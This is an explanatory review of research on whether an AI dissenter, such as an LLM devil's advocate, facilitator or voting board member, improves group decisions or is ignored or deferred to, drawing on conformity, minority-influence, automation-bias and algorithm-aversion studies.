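# Does an AI dissenter improve a group's decisions, or is it ignored or deferred to?

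## What an AI dissenter is and why a group might want one

An AI dissenter is an AI system that states or votes for a position opposed to the one a human group is heading towards. It is usually a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that can read documents and argue in ordinary language. Some company boards already use one. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, describes a director at a company that makes frequent acquisitions who asks an AI to argue against every deal. One chief executive has an AI play an activist investor, a shareholder who buys a stake to press for changes.

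This role is usually called devil's advocate, a member told to argue against the group's view whatever they believe. Stafford, the head of the board-meeting software company Diligent, told Birchall that giving the role to a machine spares boards "awkward" arguments because no member has to play it. Stafford has a product to sell, but the claim rests on two older ideas: that groups decide badly when nobody argues against them, and that people are reluctant to do so.

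### How groups go wrong

A member of a group may go along with the others because they might know something. Someone who leans against a deal, for example, could reasonably draw that conclusion on seeing five colleagues in favour. Or the member may go along to stay accepted, still thinking the deal is bad but saying yes because saying no would lose them goodwill or a promotion. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created the second situation in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put three "seniors" and one "junior" in each group, gave them reasons to prefer different options, and told the junior that part of their pay depended on the seniors' assessment. The final decision went the seniors' way about 80% of the time, though a majority of three against one would often win even without pressure.

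A dissenter could help in both cases, by giving people who conform for information a reason to think the others are mistaken and giving people who conform for acceptance company in disagreeing. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, recalls Richard Schanck's roughly ninety-year-old idea of "pluralistic ignorance", in which each member who disagrees believes they are the only one and so keeps quiet. In such a group, a single objection might bring out several more. Psychologists use the term "minority influence" for the effect that a few people with a different view have on the majority's thinking or choice.

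Groupthink is the popular name for what happens when nobody objects and a group agrees early because its members value unity over testing the decision. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea in 1971 to explain disasters such as the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs. In Janis's account, close-knit groups under stress consider few alternatives, censor their own doubts and put pressure on anyone who voices one. Janis relied on case studies of famous failures, which cannot show how often equally close-knit groups decided well. *Alive and well after 25 years* (Esser, 1998) cites a review in which most later studies gave the theory only partial support, and Aldag describes an experiment by Won-Woo Park that supported 2 of 23 predictions and found 7 relationships that were significantly opposite to those predicted.

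Aldag does not object to "groupthink" as shorthand for seeking agreement too eagerly, a tendency that Solomon Asch and others had documented before Janis wrote. But the larger theory, in which a group's closeness causes all the symptoms, lacks support.

A group can also make a bad decision without anyone being pressured. Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates, Adams and Baker. Baker has three strengths, and everyone knows about all of them. Adams has four, but only one is in the file everyone read, and each member knows a different one of the other three. Each member therefore counts three strengths for Baker and two for Adams, and arrives preferring Baker. If they pooled what they know, they would count four for Adams and three for Baker.

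Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a task like this, in which the best option becomes clear only when members pool facts that each holds alone. Pooling some of the facts may not be enough. If one member mentions their private fact about Adams, the other two now have three facts for Adams and three for Baker. The member who spoke has learned nothing new and still prefers Baker.

Groups handle such tasks badly. A meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch, reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, found that groups spent most of their time on what everybody already knew. Groups that talked more also tended to share less of the information that only one or a few members had. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008), groups picked the best candidate less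 often than they would have by guessing, even though members were paid for getting it right.

### Five roles for an AI

In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) sorted 113 papers on LLMs in human decisions by the LLM's role and identified 17 roles. Dissent is a small part of that literature. The LLM supplied counterarguments in eight papers and generated or supported a minority opinion in two, while in eleven it combined opinions or helped a group reach consensus. Five of the roles are relevant to a group that wants an AI to disagree with it, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

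An *adviser* recommends an option. It dissents only when its recommendation differs from the group's, so its disagreement is some evidence that the group is wrong, as with a doctor's second opinion. This works only if the adviser reached its view independently. Some designs show the LLM the humans' preferences before it answers, and Chappidi and colleagues warn that this can slant the answer and produce false confirmation. People may also grant an adviser less standing than a colleague. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), one participant reasoned that a team should treat an AI as a consultant rather than a member because it cannot take responsibility for what it says.

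A *programmed objector* argues against whatever the group favours because someone has instructed it to. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, built one from GPT-4o. One component summarised the emerging consensus, another wrote a gently worded counterargument, and the system posted it roughly every eight messages. Because a programmed objector objects whether the plan is good or bad, the group can learn only from its argument, not from the fact that it objected. This distinguishes it from authentic dissent, in which the dissenter holds the view they argue for.

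A *relay* speaks for a human who would rather stay silent. In the 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, some juniors could send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own among counterarguments it had written itself. The seniors could not tell which messages carried a junior's authentic dissent, and several said they gave the AI's words little weight. Juniors rated their psychological safety, roughly the feeling that one can disagree without suffering for it, at 4.25 out of 7 with no AI, 4.08 with a plain objector and 3.17 with the relay. The relay was meant to protect juniors but left them feeling less safe, apparently because they watched the group pass over their own opinions.

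A *facilitator* guides the discussion and leaves the choice to the members. It summarizes, prompts quiet members, and may object when the group agrees too quickly. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden profile with three candidates for an academic post. As new messages came in, GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100 how much a summary, a nudge or a devil's advocate message would help, and sent the highest-scoring one only if it scored above 70. GPT-5 had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could not reveal the answer. All three members picked the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without the AI and in 56.5% of groups with it. We can't tell how much of that gain came from the objections, because nearly everyone also received summaries.

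*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), an earlier experiment on facilitation, had a different result. It tested 281 groups on a hidden profile task. With GPT-4o, an older model, as facilitator, members shared more information but did not make significantly better decisions, and a human facilitator did no better. Alsobay's explanation is that the groups still did not share enough, as the choice between Adams and Baker would suggest.

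A *voting member* is an AI whose vote counts towards the group's decision. Its arguments may be no better than an adviser's, but its vote decides the outcome when the humans split evenly. AI voting members are rare on company boards, though Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has given voting rights to an AI called SKAI. Pippa Begg, whose firm builds AI software for boards, told Birchall that an AI might one day interrupt a meeting to disagree, but called a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

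### What people do with a machine's advice

Whatever its role, an AI dissenter helps a group only if the members respond to it sensibly. Research on automation has found that people sometimes ignore good advice from machines and sometimes defer to bad advice.

Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or missing what it fails to flag, without checking other evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that prompted them when to act. The aid gave no prompt for 6 of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who monitored the instruments without it. On another six occasions, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted. Students followed that advice 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters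 had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not.

Skitka calls the misses omission errors, and obeying the aid when it is wrong a commission error. A board could make either. It might fail to look for flaws in a deal because the AI raised none, or it might drop a sound deal because the AI objected. Still, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. An aid that is right often enough can leave people better off even if it makes them careless. Experience may not remove the carelessness. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

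Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing: giving a machine's advice less weight than equally good or worse human advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who named it in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in a statistical forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake, and that they avoid it even when they have watched it outperform the human. This is a problem for an AI dissenter, especially one programmed to object to every deal, because the group will see it be wrong quite often.

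Between the two lies appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that this is different from trust and from following the AI often. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well without having judged anything. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four possible outcomes when a person and an AI disagree and one of them is right. Applied to a group and its dissenter, they look like this:

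| | The group changes its decision | The group keeps its decision |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | The AI corrects an error | The group ignores good advice (under-reliance) |
| The AI is wrong | The group gives up a sound decision (over-reliance) | The group rightly rejects the objection |

People find it hard to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on individuals, the AI gave correct advice 75% of the time. Participants rejected its advice in 30.5% of all trials, and about two thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. That means they rejected correct advice 28% of the time and incorrect advice only 39% of the time.

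Changing how the AI's advice appeared on screen made people follow it more often, but did not make them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. With one version, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice; with another, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. If groups behave the same way, any measure that makes a board follow its AI dissenter more often will correct some bad decisions and spoil some good ones.

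People who worry about AI in decisions often use "rubber stamp", meaning approval without independent examination, for two opposite problems. In one, the AI approves whatever the humans want, as in the false confirmation that Chappidi and colleagues describe. Correlated errors, mistakes that two judges tend to make on the same cases, can have a similar effect even when the AI isn't biased toward agreement, because it misses the same problems as the humans.

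In the other, the humans approve whatever the AI says. Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, discusses an Australian judgment on the directors of Star Entertainment, a casino company. The court saw nothing wrong with directors using AI to get through their board papers, but criticised a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer summaries without any agreed policy. The case concerned only summaries, and Neely concedes that the court did not hold a board liable for using them. The two problems need different remedies, because an instruction to object may cure an AI that always agrees, but a more forceful AI would be a bad remedy for a deferential board.

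There are three competing expectations about how a group will respond to an AI dissenter. The first is that the AI will correct the group by voicing objections that members keep to themselves and prompting them to re-examine the evidence. The second is that members will ignore the AI because there is no person behind its objection whom they have to answer. The third is that members will defer to the AI, substituting its objection, or its silence, for their own judgment.

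## The case that an AI dissenter improves decisions

The hope that an AI dissenter will correct a group draws on about seventy years of experiments, nearly all with human dissenters. Psychologists have found that a dissenter can embolden people who privately disagree, make the others think harder, and bring out facts that members haven't shared. People who favour AI dissenters add that a machine can do this without any member facing social consequences for disagreeing.

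### Company for someone who already doubts

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiments on conformity. A student sat with six to eight others, looked at a line on a card and said aloud which of three lines on another card was the same length. The others were accomplices, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students in Asch's experiment went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

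Asch then gave the student an ally who answered correctly, and errors fell to about a quarter of their previous level. *Conformity and Deviance*, a textbook chapter, gives a conformity rate of 10.4% when the ally was a second student who knew nothing of the plan, and 5.5% when the ally was an accomplice told to answer correctly every time. Unlike the second student, the accomplice could not waver, which is encouraging for a machine ally because a board can instruct an AI to hold its position. But when the accomplice started out answering correctly and then joined the majority, conformity went back up to 28.5%. An AI that gives in as soon as the chair pushes back might leave a doubting director with almost as little support as before.

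The ally doesn't have to be right. In another version, the accomplice chose a line even further from the correct length than the majority's choice, and the students' errors still dropped to 9%. When the accomplice's wrong answer was closer to the truth than the majority's, the majority's effect fell by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate ones. On a board, an AI's far-fetched objection to an acquisition could make it easier for a director with a better objection to speak. But if the AI suggested buying half the company, the doubters might agree to that even though the deal was bad.

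Vernon Allen and John Levine took this further in 1971 with an ally whose eyesight was obviously poor: he had thick glasses and told the others he had trouble seeing the lines. His support still reduced conformity, though by less than the support of someone with normal sight. His answers provided hardly any evidence that the majority was wrong, so most of his effect must have come from the participant not being alone in disagreeing.

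If an LLM that has read the board papers agrees with a director, that should be better evidence than the ally's agreement was in Allen and Levine's study. It is harder to say whether it would also make the director feel less alone. It may not, because the ally was still a person who could look foolish in front of the others, however competent Allen and Levine made him seem.

People can influence others without being seen or heard. *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latane and Wolf, 1981) reports an experiment in which 1,008 people on a university campus answered questions about local newspapers by signing their names in a "yes" or "no" column. Some sheets already had signatures on them. A single earlier signature swayed 20% of those who would otherwise have signed in the other column, and the first signature had more effect than any later one. An AI's written dissent might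 have a similar effect, and one dissenter might provide most of the benefit. However, each signature stood for a person, and people may not count an AI's opinion as they would another person's.

An ally can only free someone to dissent if that person already disagrees with the group. The students in Asch's conformity experiments could see the right answer, but if every director on a board sincerely likes a deal, there is no silent doubter for the AI to support.

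Asch's students felt warmly towards their ally and said he inspired confidence, but denied that he was the reason for their independence. People who say an AI's objection made no difference to them could be mistaken in the same way, so studies that rely on asking them could miss its effect.

### Thinking harder about a wrong objection

The French psychologist Serge Moscovici wanted to know whether a minority could also move people who didn't already agree with it. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment he published with two colleagues in 1969. Four participants and two accomplices looked at blue slides that differed only in brightness. When the accomplices called every slide green, the participants said "green" 8.42% of the time, compared with 0.25% in groups without accomplices. When the accomplices said "green" only two thirds of the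 time, the participants said it 1.25% of the time, which was not significantly different from the groups without accomplices.

That effect was small, but the consistent pair also affected participants' private judgements afterwards. When each participant judged a series of colours running from blue to green, those who had heard the pair began calling the colours green sooner than people who had not.

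In a 1976 follow-up, a consistent majority of four accomplices got participants to say "green" aloud 40.16% of the time but did not change their later private judgements. A consistent minority of two got participants to say it only 10.07% of the time but did change those judgements. Moscovici argued that people who disagree with a majority compare their answer with everyone else's and try to close the gap. In his view, people who face a stubborn minority feel free to reject its answer, but they look at the slide again to see what the minority could mean.

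Other researchers have disputed that minorities and majorities influence people in such different ways, and Latane and Wolf argued that one process could explain both. A more obvious problem with using the experiment to recommend dissent is that the slides were blue, so any influence the accomplices had made other people's answers worse.

In *Minority Influence Theory*, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, explains that she moved from studying whether a minority persuades people to studying whether it stimulates "divergent thinking", meaning that people consider a problem from several directions. In her view, dissent can do this even when the dissenter is wrong.

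One of her experiments from the 1980s, with Kwan, shows the difference. Students looked at strings of letters with a short word in the middle and named the first word they noticed. Some then heard that most of their group had read the word backwards, seeing "won" where most people would see "now", and others heard that only one person had. Next, everyone listed all the words they could find in a new set of strings. Students who thought the majority had read backwards tended to do the same, at the expense of reading forwards. Students who thought only one person had done so read forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words.

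If boards respond in this way, a programmed objector could be useful even though most of its objections are mistaken. Directors who reject its argument against a deal might still go back to the figures because of it and notice something else.

*AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) makes the fullest argument for giving AI this role. Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, wants AI to act as a "provocateur" that criticises a person's work instead of doing it for them. It would ask where the argument is weak, what the alternatives are, and whether the task is worth doing. In his example, a history professor asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson and received a summary of "the general consensus". Nobody can mark that answer right or wrong, but a historian would ask who formed the consensus, what sources they used and who disagrees. Sarkar thinks the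 AI could have helped the reader ask these questions.

This fits board decisions better than experiments with lines or slides do. A board considering an acquisition cannot look up the correct answer, so an AI that only catches factual errors will miss much of what could go wrong. Sarkar describes the AI's provocations as "fallible" and does not expect them to reveal an objective truth.

Some of Sarkar's evidence comes from education. In one study from the 1980s, a computer periodically asked students questions, such as what image they had formed from a text, and their reading comprehension showed lasting improvement. This helps the case for AI because the questions came from a machine. But Sarkar accepts that what works for students may not work for professionals, and that constant criticism would frustrate people. He is also writing about people working alone, who have no colleagues to impress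 or majority to join.

In *It makes you think* (2025), 24 people drew up a shortlist with an AI that suggested criteria and then criticized its own suggestions. The criticisms prompted many kinds of critical thinking, from recalling relevant facts to judging the criteria. These findings were qualitative, and the researchers left measuring the size of the effect to later work. The AI was also questioning its own suggestions, which people may accept more easily than having it question theirs.

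### Facts that members keep to themselves

The benefit of dissent is easiest to see in a hidden profile, where the group already has the information it needs. In the choice between Adams and Baker, everyone arrives preferring Baker, so nobody has much reason to talk about Adams. If one member argues for Adams anyway, the other two have a reason to recall what they know about Adams, and each may mention strengths the others haven't heard of.

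Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement has this effect in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). They gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members began with different favourites did so significantly more often, even when none of them had first preferred the best candidate. The researchers attributed much of the improvement to more intense discussion.

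This may be the best evidence for an AI dissenter, because it measured decision quality and the dissenters did not need to know the answer. It also fits the gains Córdova and colleagues found with their GPT-5 facilitator, though the facilitator's summaries may have caused those gains.

But an AI dissenter would differ from the people in the 2006 experiment. Those who disagreed held the missing facts themselves, and each could use some of them to defend their favourite. An AI that has read only the shared file has no private facts. It can argue for Adams, but any improvement depends on whether the members respond with what they know or just repeat that they prefer Baker. If the AI has read everyone's files, it could list Adams's strengths, which would be more useful than arguing.

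### A dissenter with nothing to lose

Human dissenters often suffer for disagreeing. In 1951 Stanley Schachter placed three accomplices in men's discussion groups. One agreed with the group throughout, another disagreed at first but later agreed, and the third disagreed throughout. Members talked more and more to the man who kept disagreeing, and the more close-knit groups eventually rejected him. Butera and colleagues note that the attention a dissenter attracts is often an attempt to restore agreement.

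Giving someone the role of devil's advocate doesn't fully solve this. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people who played the part felt that their self-esteem and place in the group were threatened. People in this role may also argue badly for a position they don't believe in. Chiang and colleagues therefore proposed that an LLM could do the job "without compromising the psychological safety of any group member".

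*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposed an AI that relays silent members' views so that they don't have to confront the majority themselves. However, junior members who later tried such a relay felt less safe.

People who work with boards make similar claims, including Stafford's remark about avoiding "awkward" arguments. Joanne McEnteggart, whose company IQ-EQ administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that AI "can call out a director who seems to be deciding against the facts", which a fellow director might hesitate to do. Begg's interrupting AI would do much the same. All three work for companies that sell software or services to boards. In the article, they give examples of boards using AI but no evidence that those boards made better decisions.

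An AI may be more willing to dissent than a person, since it has no promotion to lose and will not tire of being the only one who objects. But someone in the group still has to take up the objection. A junior member who says "the AI has a point" is disagreeing with the seniors as openly as one who thought of the point alone, and can suffer for it in the same way.

Lee and colleagues looked for this benefit when they tested their GPT-4o objector on 12 groups, each with three seniors and one junior. Every group made one decision with the objector and one without it. The juniors' average rating of their psychological safety was 3.67 out of 7 without the AI and 4.08 with it, a difference too small to be statistically significant with only 12 juniors. Their satisfaction with the decision's quality rose significantly, from 4.08 to 4.96, and the seniors' rose from 5.72 to 6.19. However, the groups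 chose between a safe option, an ambitious one and a compromise, and no option was objectively correct, so the experiment could not show whether the AI improved their decisions.

An experiment by Chiang and colleagues suggests that people's satisfaction with their group's work is a poor measure of whether an AI dissenter improved its decisions. Groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a separate AI that was right about 66% of the time. An LLM devil's advocate argued against either that advice or the group's majority. The version that argued against the advice and replied to members during the discussion significantly improved appropriate reliance on the advice. People who worked with this version performed best, but they rated their own performance and teamwork lower than people in any other condition did.

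The devil's advocate had no significant effect on how appropriately groups used the advice when it argued against the majority, which is the role a board would want it to play. The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its arguments may have been too weak. People may also be more willing to let a machine correct another machine than to let it correct them.

### What the case assumes

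The accomplices in the classic experiments were human, and participants took them for people like themselves. Applying the results to AI assumes that a machine's dissent affects people the way a person's does. Some of the mechanisms depend on this assumption more than others. A good question about a company's debts may prompt directors to recheck the accounts whether a person or an AI asks it. But it seems that a dissenter has to be a person to make others with doubts feel less alone.

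In Latane and Wolf's theory, influence is the product of the strength of the people exerting it (including their status and ability), their closeness in space and time, and their number. Because these factors multiply, a weakness in one reduces the effect of the others. Even if an AI is capable and present at every meeting, its objections will have little influence if directors give it no standing.

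Latane and Wolf describe an argument from the theory of minority influence, made by Nemeth and two colleagues, that a lone dissenter is persuasive partly because the group could punish them. When someone keeps objecting despite that risk, the others conclude that the dissenter must be confident and committed. An AI faces no such social risk, which makes it an attractive dissenter but may also remove one of the reasons people take dissent seriously. The same doubt applies to human devil's advocates, whose objections are assigned rather than sincere.

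Optimists can reply that a dissenter can show conviction without taking a risk. In a variation on the blue-green experiment that Butera and colleagues describe, some accomplices called every slide "green". Others said "green" for the bright slides and "green-blue" for the dim ones, or the other way round. Participants thought the accomplices who varied their answers were more confident, and were more likely to follow them, apparently because the answers followed a rule and did not look stubborn. An AI that opposed some deals and supported others, for reasons the directors could understand, might earn credibility in a similar way, whereas one instructed to argue against every deal would seem more like the accomplices who always said "green".

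## The case that the group will ignore it

Members of a group can listen politely to an AI's objection and then vote as they had intended, without ever answering it. There is good reason to expect this, because an AI lacks most of what makes a human minority persuasive, and people give too little weight even to good advice, especially from a machine they have seen make mistakes.

### What makes a human minority persuasive

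In Moscovici's theory, a stubborn minority gets people to look at the facts again. Butera and colleagues explain that it does so by refusing to compromise, which keeps the disagreement open.

According to Prislin (2022) in *Minority Influence: An Agenda for Study of Social Change*, to influence a group, dissenters must stick to their position over time, agree with each other, and show independence and investment in their view "even at the price of reprisals". They must also acknowledge other people's positions, or they come across as rigid.

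An AI can easily be consistent in its dissent, but that may not persuade anyone. If a colleague keeps raising an unwelcome objection to an acquisition, the others may wonder whether she persists because she is right, whereas if an AI does the same, they can more simply assume that someone told it to object.

Experiments by Gabriel Mugny, which Butera and colleagues also describe, suggest that such explanations matter. Participants read texts from minority groups, such as environmentalists. Some texts described the group as "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, while others described it as "rather" in favour on some. Participants judged both kinds of group equally consistent, but the milder texts generally changed participants' stated opinions more. In some of the studies, uncompromising groups had less influence when people could attribute the rigidity to the members'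 personalities. Directors could similarly dismiss anything an AI says by attributing it to its programming.

An AI also has nothing to lose by dissenting, so people won't see in it the conviction they see in a dissenter who risks punishment. Directors who fall out with a colleague have to keep working with her, so they have a reason to settle the disagreement. They have no such reason with an AI, and can end the conflict by closing a window. Butera and colleagues cite 1979 research in which persistent dissenters had less influence in close-knit groups, especially when the group could easily reject them.

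It also matters whether people see the dissenter as one of them. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*, summarise a meta-analysis of 97 experiments on minority influence. People agreed with a minority less when researchers asked about its position directly than when they asked indirectly. For example, someone who had heard a minority blame corporations for pollution might not endorse that claim but might become less inclined to blame individuals. People held back even when they answered in private, so worry about what others would think was not the only reason. They apparently also did not want to think of themselves as siding with the minority.

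This reluctance appeared when the minority was an unusual social group, but not when it was defined only by its size, such as 18% of the population. In their own experiment, Wood and colleagues told people that a minority group shared their opinion. Those who defined themselves in opposition to the group moved away from that opinion.

A director who prides herself on her business judgement might be just as reluctant to side with a computer. The experiment with seniors and juniors gives some sign of this. Lee and Lee (2026) report in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* that the seniors discounted the AI's messages because they saw them as non-human. But people may not look down on an AI as they do on a group they dislike. Wood and colleagues point out that researchers often define minorities as having no special competence or status. If directors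 see the AI as an expert, research on how people use advice may be a better guide than research on minorities.

### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists usually study this by asking someone for a numerical estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate, and letting them revise their own. They then calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved as a share of the distance to the adviser's estimate:

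weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a director thinks a company is worth $200 million and the AI estimates $100 million. If she lowers her estimate to $170 million, she has moved $30 million of the $100 million between them, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she ignored the AI and 1 if she adopted its figure.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. At that weight, the director would lower her estimate to $161 million. If the asking price were $160 million, she would still vote for the deal. If she gave the AI's estimate the same weight as her own, she would lower hers to $150 million and vote against it.

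Bailey and colleagues treat equal weighting as the rational benchmark because averaging tends to cancel out independent errors. If the company is really worth $140 million, the director's first estimate is $60 million too high and the AI's is $40 million too low, but their average is only $10 million too high. When both estimates are too high or both are too low, the errors don't cancel, but the average is no further out than the two estimates are on average.

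The weight people gave to advice depended on how researchers described the adviser: 0.32 if the description suggested low-quality advice, 0.37 if it was neutral and 0.48 if it suggested expertise. In the example, the director would reject the deal only if she thought of the AI as an expert.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives two explanations for why people discount advice. They stay too close to their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. An LLM can help with the second problem by explaining its objection. It can do less to move directors away from their first estimate, particularly if they have spent months preparing a deal. People also take less advice when they are confident, and directors who all agree have some reason to be confident.

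An average can hide differences between people. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports Soll and Larrick's warning that people may not all be making the same partial adjustment. On a board, some directors might split the difference with the AI while others ignore it completely.

Not all of these findings support the pessimists. When people knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they gave advice a weight of 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions, compared with 0.35 on questions with a definite answer. The value of an acquisition is clearly a question of the first kind. Bailey and colleagues also left out group decisions, and most of their participants dealt with an adviser anonymously through a computer, so the average for a board could be higher or lower.

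Equal weighting also makes sense only if the adviser is trying to be accurate. An AI instructed to argue against every deal might give a low valuation whatever the company was worth, so a director could reasonably discount that valuation heavily.

### After the machine makes a mistake

People may discount a machine's advice further once they have seen it fail. In their first experiment on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people to play a business school's admissions officer. Participants saw details of real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model used the same information to predict the same outcome.

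One group of participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the correct answers. A second group saw how the model did on 15 students, a third saw both their own results and the model's, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own forecasts $1.38.

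People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Confidence in the model averaged 2.49 out of 5 among people who had seen only its results and 3.04 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves, even though those mistakes were larger than the model's. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet people who saw both were among the least likely to choose it.

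The participants rated the model better than people at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were also more willing to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves. This works against an AI dissenter, because the directors it disagrees with are usually defending their own judgement.

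An optimist could reply that people turned against the model only after seeing it err. Participants who had seen no results were more confident in the model than in themselves. Similarly, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) say in *Algorithm appreciation* that people in earlier research preferred human judgement mostly in matters of taste, such as films and jokes, or after watching an algorithm make mistakes. A board might therefore be willing to listen to its AI at first.

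That willingness may not last. Directors who overrule the AI and see the deal succeed will know that its objection was wrong, but if they drop a deal on its advice, they may never find out whether it was right. They could therefore remember the AI mainly for opposing a good acquisition, even if it had saved them from several bad ones.

People may accept a machine's judgement more readily if they can change it a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast students' scores on a mathematics test and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, so people can be reluctant to use a model even when they have only been told that it is imperfect. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a later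 experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by just 2 percentiles raised the share from 47% to 68%. People who could make these small adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model.

A board could try something similar by treating the AI's objection as a proposal it can amend. Directors might lower their offer or add a condition instead of choosing between the deal and the objection. But they could also change the objection until it was no longer useful. In another of the experiments, people could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by as much as they liked. Many more people chose the model than when its forecasts were fixed, but they forecast no better overall, partly because some changed its forecasts so much.

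### An AI with an equal vote

The people in these experiments worked alone with a formula that could not respond to their arguments. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to an AI board member. They put 20 English teachers into pairs and gave each pair an AI called AESER as a third member, with the same right to speak and vote as the teachers. Each group ranked three school essays. The members read the essays separately for 15 minutes, presented their rankings, discussed them for up to 15 minutes and then decided by majority vote.

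Twelve of the 20 teachers said they appreciated AESER's questions, which made them reflect on their scores, and one said it did not seem afraid to express its opinions. But most of the discussion took place between the two humans. One teacher said that AESER had "no presence", and another called it "very rigid" because it hardly changed its position after presenting its ranking. Eleven preferred it to work as an assistant. Eight supported giving it an equal vote, five strongly opposed this, and others wanted its vote to count for less or wanted more time to build trust in it.

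AESER was very limited by current standards. A model trained on about a thousand student essays produced its scores and picked out sentences to justify them. Without the teachers' knowledge, a researcher chose its replies from a prepared set, and a computer voice read them out. When one teacher asked what AESER thought of the two humans' conflicting views, it had no suitable reply. A current LLM could answer that question, follow the discussion and change its position in response to a good argument.

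Some objections would remain even if the AI improved. One teacher felt that an AI whose scores differed from hers would weaken her control over her own teaching. Zheng and colleagues also report that several participants would not want an AI as an equal member even if the technology became very good.

However, judging by their votes, the teachers did not ignore AESER. Nine of the ten groups ended with the ranking AESER first proposed, and 7 of the 11 teachers who initially disagreed with that ranking adopted it. Those who changed their minds often said that the other teacher had persuaded them.

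In seven of the groups, AESER agreed with one teacher from the start, which left the other outnumbered. Judging by the figures, it began alone against both teachers in only two groups. One of those groups adopted its ranking, and in the other AESER changed its vote at the teachers' suggestion. The experiment therefore shows little about how groups treat an AI that disagrees with everyone, and more about what happens when an AI sides with one person against another. One teacher, who had heard her colleague's arguments and still disagreed, said "I doubted myself" when she saw that the AI had given the same ranking as her colleague.

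## The case that the group will defer to it

An AI that can make an experienced teacher doubt her own reading of an essay might also make a board abandon a sound plan. Directors could assume that the AI objected because it found something they missed, and stop arguing. This would be harder to notice than neglect, which leaves unanswered objections behind. When a board drops a deal because the AI opposed it, the result looks the same whether the AI corrected a mistake or caused one. Directors could also stop debating when the AI raises no objection, if they take its silence as a sign that there is nothing left to find.

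### Obeying a machine that the instruments contradict

The main evidence that a group will defer to an AI dissenter comes from simulated flights that Skitka ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students followed most of a monitoring aid's wrong prompts, even though the gauges and map on the same screen contradicted it. Skitka reports that only one student resisted all six wrong prompts, while 23% followed every one.

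The students guessed afterwards that about 82% of the aid's instructions had been correct, when the true figure was 94%. People can apparently underrate a machine and still do what it recommends, so reminding directors that AI makes mistakes may not change much. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

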